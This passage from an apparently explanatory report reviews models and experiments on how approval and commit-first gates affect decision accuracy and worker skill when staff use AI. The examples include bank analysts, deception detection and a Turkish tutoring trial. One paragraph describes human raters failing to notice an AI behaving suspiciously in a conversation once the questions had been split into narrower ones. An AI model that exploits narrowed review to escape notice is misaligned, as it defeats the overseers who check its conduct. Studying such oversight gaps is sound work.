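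| Month | Skill, no gate | Skill, gate | Output, no gate | Output, gate | Gate's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.150 | 1.100 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.055 | 1.040 | −0.19 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.988 | 0.997 | −0.20 |
| 24 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.906 | 0.945 | +0.11 |
| 36 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.866 | 0.920 | +0.68 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.894 | Keeps growing |

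In this example, the bank's accumulated loss from the gate peaks at only about a fifth of one month's unaided output. But a manager who moves to another job after 18 months would leave before the bank had recovered that loss, and her record would look slightly better if she had never introduced the gate. Discounting later output would delay the recovery further.

The gate is only the second-best policy here, because both versions of the analyst end up below 1, the output she would have had without AI. At these values, a bank that cared only about the long run would do better to remove the drafting system than to add a gate to it.

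A better AI reverses the result. If a rises from 1.2 to 2 and the other values stay fixed, the analyst's output starts at 1.55 without the gate and 1.30 with it. In the long run it falls to 1.225 without the gate and 1.094 with it, so output with the gate never catches up. The gate still leaves her with more skill, 0.75 against 0.5, but in this equation the extra skill adds less than the AI output she gives up. With the other values fixed, the gate raises long-run output only if a is below about 1.48. The gate's effect therefore depends on the AI as well as the person, and a gate that raises long-run output with one version of the drafting system may lower it with the next.

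### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the gate makes the analyst do more of the work. If she enters a placeholder answer instead, her AI use stays at 0.5 and her skill still falls to 0.5. If the time spent filling in the form reduces her output by 0.05, she produces 1.10 at first and 0.775 in the long run. The gate then lowers her output every day without preserving any skill. The model cannot predict whether an analyst will do the work or enter a placeholder.

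Caosun and Aral model something like a commit-first gate, which they call "reason before AI". In their example, junior lawyers draft an analysis before seeing the AI's version. This design lowers a and raises b in their model, so output depends less on the tool and more on the person. But skill in their equation depends only on u, so if the lawyers keep using AI at the same intensity, their skill erodes just as fast. The equation therefore omits a benefit they argue for in the text, that active review helps maintain expertise. Treating the gate as a cut in u instead captures the practice it provides but ignores any improvement in how people use the AI's output.

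The equation also has no term for days when the AI is unavailable. In the example with a = 2, the ungated analyst produces 0.5 on such a day and the gated analyst 0.75. Ignoring the practice that outages themselves would give, the AI would have to be down about 34% of the time for this advantage to offset the output lost to the gate in the long run. No bank would tolerate nearly that much downtime. But if skill were worth ten times as much during a failure as on an ordinary day, because an unaided analyst would be the only thing preventing a large bad loan, failures on 5% of days would be enough. Much of the case for gates therefore depends on rare, expensive failures, which are hard to quantify.

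Other simplifications could favour either side. Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces skill, which excludes systems that teach their users. They model only one skill, so if an analyst gets worse at reading accounts but better at evaluating AI output, the model captures only the loss. They also hold b constant, though they concede that people may shift from active use to passive acceptance as a tool becomes familiar. Skill in their model changes smoothly and predictably, whereas *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) proposes a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the odds of what happens next without fixing the result.

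### When the AI can fail and workers can leave

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) build AI failure into their model from the start. A firm operates for two periods with an AI that outperforms the worker whenever it functions. The firm chooses "engagement", the share of the workflow that it routes through the worker. The ways they list to raise engagement include handling some cases without AI and using protocols that make people commit to a judgment before consulting the AI. Engagement is therefore closer to a gate than u is.

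Engagement lowers output while the AI is working, because the worker is worse at the task than the AI. When the AI fails, the worker does the job alone, and her skill determines how much she produces. The firm therefore gives up some output now so that she can produce more when the AI fails.

How much the worker learns depends on how often the AI fails. If f is the probability of failure, the learning term is proportional to f(1 − f). Singh and colleagues reason that a worker needs a working AI to learn from and some failures to practise on. The value of f(1 − f) is 0.25 when the AI fails half the time, 0.09 when it fails on one case in ten, and about 0.01 when it fails on one in a hundred. Skill erodes fastest when the AI nearly always works and nobody engages the worker.

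The engagement needed to keep skill constant, meaning the share of work routed through the person, is E/(E + Lf), where E is the speed of erosion, L the speed of learning and f the AI's failure rate. With E at 0.3 and L at 0.5, as in two of the paper's illustrations, the firm has to route 55% of the work through the person if the AI fails on half of cases, 86% if it fails on one in ten, and 98% if it fails on one in a hundred. As AI improves, a gate that covers a fixed share of cases would therefore stop being enough to maintain skill. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants without using a mathematical model.

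The practices that preserve workers' skill may not be the most profitable ones for a firm. If workers cannot leave, a more reliable AI gives the firm less reason to engage them, since it will seldom need them as a fallback. If they can leave, engagement also helps the firm recruit. The model has two identical firms that pay the same market wage, so they compete for workers through the skill that a job builds. When the AI is nearly perfect, a few more failures make engagement more instructive and the job more attractive, so the firm engages people more. Once failures are common, they reduce the profit on each worker, so attracting more workers is worth less. Engagement is therefore highest at an intermediate failure rate. In the paper's illustration, the peak comes when the AI fails about half the time, which no bank would accept from a drafting system, so only the shape of the curve is informative.

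The hump depends on how the model assumes people learn. Singh and colleagues found that it weakens or disappears if people learn only from working with the AI or only from its failures. A commit-first gate has the analyst make a full judgment even when the AI is working perfectly. She therefore gets practice without the failures that the f(1 − f) term requires, and could learn more than the model allows when the AI rarely fails.

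"Failure" here also means a failure that somebody notices, such as an outage, a blocked request or a draft that does not pass validation, so the worker knows to take over. The draft that counted the warehouse sale as ordinary earnings would not qualify, because its error was hidden. The model does not include the benefit of a worker catching such errors.

Mobility also changes whom the firm invests in. If workers cannot leave, the firm engages the least skilled most, because they are furthest below the AI and gain more skill from each unit of engagement. The firm also pays less for that skill, since wages rise more steeply at the top of the scale. If workers can leave, the firm has a reason to engage those just below the AI's level. Engaging them loses little output, and added skill raises their future wages the most, so they are more likely to choose an employer for the chance to build it.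 A bank with low turnover would therefore put its gates in front of first-year analysts, while a bank that competes for staff might reserve demanding unaided work for its stronger people. The second policy would not reduce the risk of never-skilling among the least skilled workers, where it is greatest.

Competition can reduce investment in skill. When workers respond only weakly to what a job teaches, each firm invests no more than it would if workers could not leave, and typically less, because part of the benefit goes to a rival. In another of the paper's examples, two identical firms split into one that trains its workers fully and one that does not train them at all. The second earns more, 7.732 per worker against 7.465, because it can hire people the first has trained. The example shows that such free-riding is possible but not how common it would be, since it assumes an AI that fails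 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second.

### How skills can split

An average can hide very different outcomes for individual workers. In Caosun and Aral's model, if b is below 1, AI helps weaker workers most, so the best policy gives them more of it. They then lose skill and need AI even more, while stronger workers use it less, keep practising and improve. Under some conditions the two groups never converge. For example, with b = 0.3, full skill set at 5 and slow learning (k = 0.1), workers whose skill starts above about 1.67 eventually reach 5, and those who start below that level fall to zero.

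This is a reason to keep a gate in place until a novice passes the skill threshold, and then remove it. In the same example, a beginner with no skill who worked entirely without AI would cross the threshold after about four years. Her best policy would then be to use little AI, and she would keep improving without the gate. If the bank removed the gate after two years, her skill would decline.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose how hard to work. When the AI is reliable, they stop once effort, skill and AI assistance together reach a target, so more assistance means less effort. Because effort builds skill and skill decays on its own, better AI moves people toward lower skill levels. Output can fall as a result, even though AI helps at every skill level.

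A made-up example of a bank shows how both can be true. Before the bank adopts AI, 60% of its analysts are experts who each produce 100 units of work and the rest are beginners who each produce 40, so average output is 76. The AI raises experts to 105 and beginners to 50, but over the years the share of experts falls to 30%, and average output drops to 66.5. Aouad and colleagues prove that such a decline can occur when skill decays fast enough and is more sensitive to AI than output is. They do not expect it for foundational skills that people hardly forget. Newly learned and advanced skills are at greater risk.

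Aouad and colleagues define skill polarisation as a long-run distribution of skill with more than one peak. It can emerge when the AI is unreliable and people differ in AI literacy, the ability to judge its output. Less skilled people normally put in more effort, which tends to narrow differences in skill. This pattern can reverse when skilled people are also better at recognising bad output, so that they put in more effort, gain more skill and move further ahead. Aouad and colleagues suggest that designers could add "usage frictions" to make people put in effort and check what the AI produces. A gate would be one such friction, but the paper does not compare designs.

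### Two stable outcomes

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population in which people work either alone or with AI and copy what seems to work for others. Working alone builds skill and benefits people in proportion to the skill they have. Working with AI reduces skill and benefits everyone equally, but this benefit shrinks as more people use AI because their outputs become alike.

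As people adopt AI, their skills decline, which makes working alone less beneficial and leads more people to adopt AI. If this effect outweighs the lost originality by enough, the population has two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and the other with heavy use and low skill. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts. In the simplified version of the model, adoption jumps to the high state once the benefit of AI exceeds about 0.93, on a scale where a fully skilled person working alone gets a benefit of 1, and falls back only when the benefit of AI drops below about 0.33.

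Frigerio and colleagues do not model gates, but a gate could be added to their model as something that makes AI less convenient and so lowers its benefit. Suppose the benefit is 0.6, where both states are stable. If the workforce already depended on AI, a mild gate would not change that, because the benefit would have to fall below 0.33. Once skills had recovered, the bank could relax the gate and people would still work mostly alone. Introducing a gate early would sacrifice much less of AI's benefit than introducing it late.

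The full simulation gives less extreme results. People who keep working without AI stay more skilled than the average, which protects them from the general decline. When skills change about as fast as people change their habits, the range with two stable states shrinks to roughly 0.79 to 0.96. Lasting habits also divide the population, though. With 40% of people using AI, average skill is 0.60 whether everyone alternates between the two ways of working or each person sticks to one. Most people have middling skill if they alternate, but cluster near the top and the bottom if they don't. A bank that wants every analyst to keep some skill should therefore rotate unaided work among them, even if a permanent team of specialists would produce the same average.

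The lost-originality effect fits illustration or fiction better than lending, because a credit memo is no less useful when other memos resemble it. If the effect does little to slow adoption, the model predicts a wider range in which a workforce can get stuck with heavy AI use.

### Which values come from measurement

All the values in the gate example are invented, and most of those in the published models are illustrative. Caosun and Aral state that neither a nor b is "directly observable". They offer only a rough test: if experienced staff use a tool more than juniors do on the same task, b is probably high.

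Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, comes closest to using real data. The working paper extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Based on field experiments, it sets productivity gains at 49% for juniors on work that can be written as rules and 19% for seniors on work that relies on judgment. Catrinescu assumes the path of adoption, however, and calls the rate at which AI absorbs expert knowledge the model's least identified parameter. In the model, people can become senior only by practising on tasks the AI does not cover, and these become fewer as the AI improves. A firm that wants to train its own experts then has to reserve such tasks for juniors.

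Singh and colleagues explain how a firm could measure each of their quantities. It could estimate capability from tasks the AI completes alone, failure from the cases the AI cannot handle, and skill from tasks that staff do without AI. To measure erosion and learning, it would need to test the same people repeatedly. But their own figures use illustrative values. All these papers cite evidence that skill can decline, either from trials that tested people after removing the AI or from observations of working doctors, but that evidence does not supply the rates the equations need.

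The speed of skill change, k, has the most effect on when a gate's benefits arrive. Caosun and Aral's usual value of 0.3 means that half of a lost skill returns after 2.3 years of unaided work. Frigerio and colleagues cite research on disuse that implies cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months. In the gate example, the gated analyst's output overtakes the ungated analyst's after about 0.8 half-lives, and she has made up the output she lost earlier after about 1.75. With a half-life of 2.3 years, these points come after about 22 months and four years. With a half-life of three months, they come after about ten weeks and just over five months. The size of the cut in u is just as uncertain, because none of these papers estimates how much a gate changes the way people use AI.

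## Experiments on whether a gate improves decisions

Experiments can measure how people's decisions change when a process makes them judge an AI's output, whereas the mathematical models have to assume it. Whether the change helps depends largely on how often the AI is wrong.

### When an approval gate raises accuracy

An approval gate raises accuracy if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, c the share of those wrong answers that reviewers correct, and f the share of right answers that they spoil. Compared with letting everything through unchecked, the gate changes accuracy by

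ec − (1 − e)f.

Suppose an analyst corrects 40% of the bad drafts and spoils 5% of the good ones, so c = 0.4 and f = 0.05. If the AI gets 20 of every 100 memos wrong, she corrects 8 and spoils 4, so the gate raises accuracy by 4 points. If a new version of the AI gets only 10 wrong and her rates stay the same, she corrects 4 and spoils 4.5, so the gate lowers accuracy by half a point. The gate breaks even when the AI's error rate, e, equals f/(c + f), which is about 11% here.

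Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost a bank more than others. If correcting a bad draft saves twice as much as spoiling a good one costs, the gate in front of the better AI, where reviewers correct 4 drafts and spoil 4.5 per 100 memos, has a net benefit of 2 × 4 − 4.5 = 3.5 times the cost of one spoiled draft. A gate that lowers accuracy can therefore still pay for itself if reviewers catch the expensive errors.

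The calculation also assumes that c stays the same when the AI improves. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, starts from a model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI gets better, so a high-performing algorithm may lead to worse combined results than a weaker one. If the analyst's c fell from 0.4 to 0.2 with the better AI, the gate would lower accuracy by 2.5 points instead of half a point.

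### A hundred experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This arrangement resembles an approval gate, although most of the experiments were not about gates.

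People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The first result is reassuring for an organisation that must keep a person in the process for legal reasons. An organisation that is free to choose would, on average, have done better to use only the person or only the AI, whichever was better alone.

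When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion.

They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To score 17 points higher than the AI alone, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. The error rate e was the same in both tasks,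 so the difference came from c and f.

Two popular additions, showing an explanation of the AI's answer and showing how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average. The type of work did matter. When people chose between set options, people and AI together performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They performed 0.19 better in tasks where people created something, but with only 34 results, that gain could have been due to chance. A credit memo involves both types of work, since the analyst writes a text and recommends for or against a loan. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't be used to predict what would happen in a particular bank.

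### A newer AI and less room for people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied the same issue with a more capable AI. They collected 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority vote of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time.

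Xu and colleagues then tried rules that used the human answer when the AI's confidence was low, much like a gate that applies only to doubtful cases. The best rules reached 69.3%, 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. They estimated that the study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. The rules could not identify those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

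Xu and colleagues also tested two ways of helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. In one, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. The raters had mostly picked up correct answers from the AI, with little sign that they had become better at catching its errors.

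In the other, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to a person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but not on detecting deception. When raters had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the smaller questions were about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, so nobody considered the suspicious behaviour. Narrowing what people review carries this risk.

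Experts might have added more than these raters did, especially on the scientific questions. But models stronger than GPT-5-mini are now in use, and they leave fewer errors for anyone to correct.

### Making people think before they accept

If reviewers catch too few errors, a gate could make them think harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the experiment on cognitive forcing that later work usually starts from. Participants recruited online looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

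The analysis covered 199 people. Some had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button to see it.
- Update: the person made a decision, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

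The update design is a commit-first gate. When people see the suggestion immediately and then decide, the design is close to an approval gate. The table combines the three forcing designs and shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
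| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did far worse than people with no AI. Forcing recovered nearly half of that loss. Across all meals, however, forcing made no significant difference, and every group did worse than the AI would have done alone.

A rough calculation from these averages shows why. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so people who saw its suggestion at once must have been right on about 72% of the meals where the AI was right. With forcing, the figure is about 67%. In terms of the accuracy condition, forcing raised c from 0.08 to 0.27 but also raised f from about 0.28 to 0.33. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the small rise in f cancelled most of the large rise in c. The same gate would do better with a less accurate AI, or where following a wrong suggestion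 does more harm than failing to follow a correct one.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports slowing people down in some way but does not show that a commit-first gate works better than a 30-second delay. Buçinca and colleagues do, however, cite a study by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation.

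Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones. They also tended to do best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. An employer that chooses a gate by staff preference might therefore pick the one that catches the fewest errors.

The benefit also varied between participants. Buçinca and colleagues divided them by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, the latter not a significant change. Both groups got much better at the easier step of identifying the ingredient. Surprisingly, the high scorers were the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

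### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now produce a plan before carrying it out, so reviewers have more to judge than a single suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find its mistakes. Each of the 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated.

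One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan, choosing from a list or writing their own answer. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, which shows whether they had noticed the error. All four groups went through something like an approval gate, since they saw the AI's work before they judged it.

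People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who imagined a failed step accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed", so this comparison gives no firm evidence that adding questions is better than adding none.

A second analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback, although the simple averages had given the assumptions group the highest accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent, but they point in opposite directions. One possible explanation is that the outcome was reversed in the adjusted analysis, so that accurate feedback was counted as inaccurate and vice versa. This would also explain why that analysis shows higher accuracy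 on tasks with planted errors, while the simple averages show lower accuracy. If so, the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions questions over having none. Until this is resolved, the experiment cannot support adding such questions to a bank's approval screen.

Interviews with 12 other people help explain how the questions work. Several participants had skipped the plan or the source documents and went back to them to answer the questions. One had only a vague impression of a draft until the question about assumptions led them to notice that the AI had relied on information it never received. A similar discovery would expose the warehouse sale. Others found the questions redundant or said the questions interrupted their thinking.

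Participants' opinions again did not match the results. They rated the two sets of questions combined as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce acceptance of flawed work compared with any other group.

### Two people and an AI that do not confer

Another approach never shows people the AI's answer. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie. The first person goes through a commit-first gate with no chance to revise, so she cannot swap a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

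*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, where the AI recommends and a person decides. It used ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Two datasets concern skin cancer, two concern colonoscopy and three concern online reviews. The others cover deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again.

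Berger and colleagues simulated the tree procedure using answers that people had given without AI. They formed every possible pair of people for each case and counted how often the procedure would have produced the right answer.

The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Four of the datasets also included participants who received explanations with the advice, in 16 versions overall. The tree was more accurate than 11 of these versions, about as accurate as two, and less accurate than three. All three came from the study of fake hotel reviews, where the tiebreaker was little better than chance because people without AI were right 51% of the time.

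People who received advice lost accuracy mainly because they ignored good advice. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those. In about 13 cases, the person was right and the AI was wrong, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. The tiebreaker in the tree, who had not seen the AI's answer, agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and disagreed in 47% of those where it was wrong. On these figures, the tree settles about 21 of the 34 disputes correctly, compared with about 17.5 when people receive advice.

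This is underreliance, whereas participants in the meal experiment overrelied on the AI. The order of events may explain part of the contrast. In the deepfake and rearrest datasets, people went through a commit-first gate: they answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own. They may have been reluctant to abandon their first answer. The tasks and participants also differed, so order is not the only possible explanation.

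When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI. It was still more accurate than advice overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree beat advice by 10.4 points. This is a risk for a bank that sets up a gate mainly to stop rare, expensive AI errors, because more of those errors would get through the tree than through ordinary advice.

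The tree also uses more human labour. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% of cases for book reviews and up to 49% for fake hotel reviews, so 100 cases took between 122 and 149 human judgments instead of 100. Some of the gain could come from asking more people. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), addressed this by comparing the tree with a majority vote of three people. Across six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, so the AI's vote contributed to the gain.

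A real tiebreaker might behave differently from a simulated one. A senior banker who receives a disputed memo knows that somebody disagreed and may learn which of the two answers came from the AI, so automation bias could return at the second step. Testing this would require running the tree in a workplace.

### How much skill the tree needs

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the tree's accuracy. It assumes that everyone's errors are independent and that both people are equally good. If p is the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, the tree is right with probability

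pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap.

The three terms cover the ways to reach a right answer: the person and the AI are both right, the person and the tiebreaker outvote a wrong AI, or the AI and the tiebreaker outvote a wrong person. With people at 0.7 and the AI at 0.8, this gives

0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826,

which is better than either alone. If the people's accuracy falls to 0.6, the result is

0.48 + 0.072 + 0.192 = 0.744,

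which is below the AI's 0.8. The less skilled staff also disagree with the AI more often, so the share of cases that need a tiebreaker rises from 38% to 44%. The bank would be paying for more labour and getting worse decisions than the AI would make alone.

Under the formula, the tree beats the AI only if the odds that a person is right exceed the square root of the odds that the AI is right. An AI with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so a person needs odds better than 2 to 1, which means accuracy above about 67%.

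| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy each person needs for the tree to beat it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 75.0% |
| 95% | 81.3% |
| 98% | 87.5% |

Staff with 70% accuracy pass the test with the first AI but not with the second, because the tree reaches only 86.8% with the second. The procedure therefore depends on the skill it is meant to protect. If staff lose skill while the AI improves, both changes bring the tree closer to the point where it does harm.

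A stronger tiebreaker can make up for a weak first judge. If the first person is right 60% of the time, and the AI and the tiebreaker are each right 80% of the time, the tree is right 83.2% of the time. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI, using a high performer as tiebreaker raised weak performers' results by 17 points compared with AI advice. A weak tiebreaker lowered everyone else's results. Berger and colleagues recommend giving the role to senior staff, who would then see only the disputed cases. That works as long as the bank has senior staff who learned to assess borrowers themselves, and never-skilling would prevent new staff from learning to do so.

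It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. The datasets show signs of this, since tiebreakers were right in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right but only 47% of those where it was wrong. When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the case never reaches the tiebreaker. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues calculated that the tree can never beat both the AI and a human majority vote when people's answers closely resemble both each other's and the AI's.

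### Loans, investments and X-rays

In the experiment closest to the credit memo, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The researchers gave the evaluators either limited or rich information and varied whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone.

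Lu said in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators overruled it. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often. In terms of the accuracy condition, these evaluators raised f faster than c.

Evaluators correctly disagreed with the algorithm when its output seemed inconsistent, for example when the factors it highlighted did not fit the case. Seeing the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. According to Lu, the collaboration reduced rejections of good borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of risky ones.

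An explanation can help only if it contains a clue that the answer is wrong, which may reconcile this with the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that explanations make no difference on average. A draft that calls the furniture maker's earnings stable contains such a clue if it also lists the sale of a warehouse. If it leaves out the sale, even a good explanation of its ratio won't reveal the error.

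Wang and colleagues varied what the evaluators saw, but not whether they had to commit to an answer first. The experiment therefore supports a well-designed approval gate but does not show whether a commit-first gate would have done better.

Loan officers can also add information that the AI lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied records from a small-business lender whose officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit when they collected and used more soft information, such as impressions of a borrower that don't fit into a data field. They added less when their own interests differed from the lender's. The study is observational, so better officers may simply collect more information. Still, the results suggest that a gate works better when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't.

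An approval gate may have benefits other than more accurate decisions. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank and gave customers investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow advice when a banker was involved, especially for riskier decisions. This left them better off in this setting, but following bad advice as readily would have cost them money.

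Radiology would suit a test of commit-first gates, because a radiologist can record a reading of a scan before the AI's result appears. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, while information about the patient's background did. These results do not show whether recording a reading first would have made the predictions more useful. The medical datasets in *Beyond AI advice* do not answer that question for radiologists either, because they come from dermatologists and doctors who perform colonoscopies.

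### Results from a single session

Most of these experiments were short. The meal task took about 15 minutes and the writing tasks about an hour. Participants had little opportunity to get bored, develop shortcuts or improve, and they had no other work waiting. The extra minutes a gate takes also matter less to a paid participant than to a loan officer with 40 applications to finish.

Even modest practice can change whether AI assistance helps. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier study of fact-checking, gave raters different kinds of help on questions where the AI had low confidence. As raters improved with practice, even showing them only the evidence stopped helping, and help that led them towards an answer became harmful. A gate that raises accuracy at first may therefore lower it later, even if the AI and the cases stay the same.

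That study measured how well raters worked with or without help, and the field experiments in banking measured the quality and results of decisions. None of them measured how well people worked alone after weeks or months of working with a gate. Berger and colleagues argue that the hybrid confirmation tree may protect human judgment by keeping it separate from the AI's, but their data consist of answers people had already given. Their formula treats p as fixed, and the experiments on accuracy do not show whether making those judgments would raise it.

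## Experiments that test people after the AI is taken away

To find out how AI affects unaided skill, researchers have to test people without it. They usually assign people at random to practise a task with or without AI, then give everyone the same test with no AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in test scores should come from the practice and not from who chose to use AI. Better experiments also test everyone at the start, or wait days or weeks before the final test.

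A score earned with the AI can't replace a test without it, because the score depends on the software as well as the person. A higher score with the AI can even accompany worse performance without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), board-game players who asked the AI for solutions more often scored higher while they had it, but tended to score lower afterwards without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the learners' results improved when they were unsupervised but got worse in supervised tests of what they had retained. Both findings are observational, but they show how an organisation that measures only aided work could mistake a loss of skill for a gain.

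### Answers and hints for Turkish pupils

The best-known randomised experiment took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes the design, based on an earlier draft of the paper.

Nearly a thousand pupils in grades nine to eleven took part. Teachers first reviewed a maths topic with each class, which then practised in one of three ways, assigned at random. Some classes had no AI, others had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that would give answers, and the rest had a tutor built on the same model that gave hints but did not directly reveal the answer. Everyone then took a test without AI. The researchers ran this cycle four times, with 90 minutes of practice on a different topic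 each time.

Pupils with the answer-giving chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI but scored 17% lower on the test. Pupils with the hints-only tutor solved 127% more practice problems and scored about the same on the test as pupils without AI. These percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI had solved 40 of 100 practice problems and scored 60 on the test, the chatbot group would have solved about 59 and scored about 50, and the tutor group would have solved about 91 and scored about 60.

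The hints therefore avoided the harm but did not improve learning, even though practice scores more than doubled. Pupils who had used the chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the test. A bank that asked its analysts whether the drafting system was teaching them anything could get an equally unreliable answer.

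The hints may not explain all of the difference between the two AI groups, because the tutor was also more accurate. The researchers had given it the correct solutions, whereas the ordinary chatbot solved about half of the problems correctly. The chatbot's arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its method 42% of the time. Some pupils may have done badly on the test because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods (mis-skilling), rather than because it did their work for them.

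The hints-only tutor resembles a judgment gate because the pupil still has to work out the answer. But its rule only limited what the AI could reveal, so a pupil could keep asking for hints without ever committing to an answer. A judgment gate requires the person to do something specific before work can continue. For example, a commit-first gate would require pupils to attempt an answer before they got the first hint.

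### Does the harm come from wrong answers?

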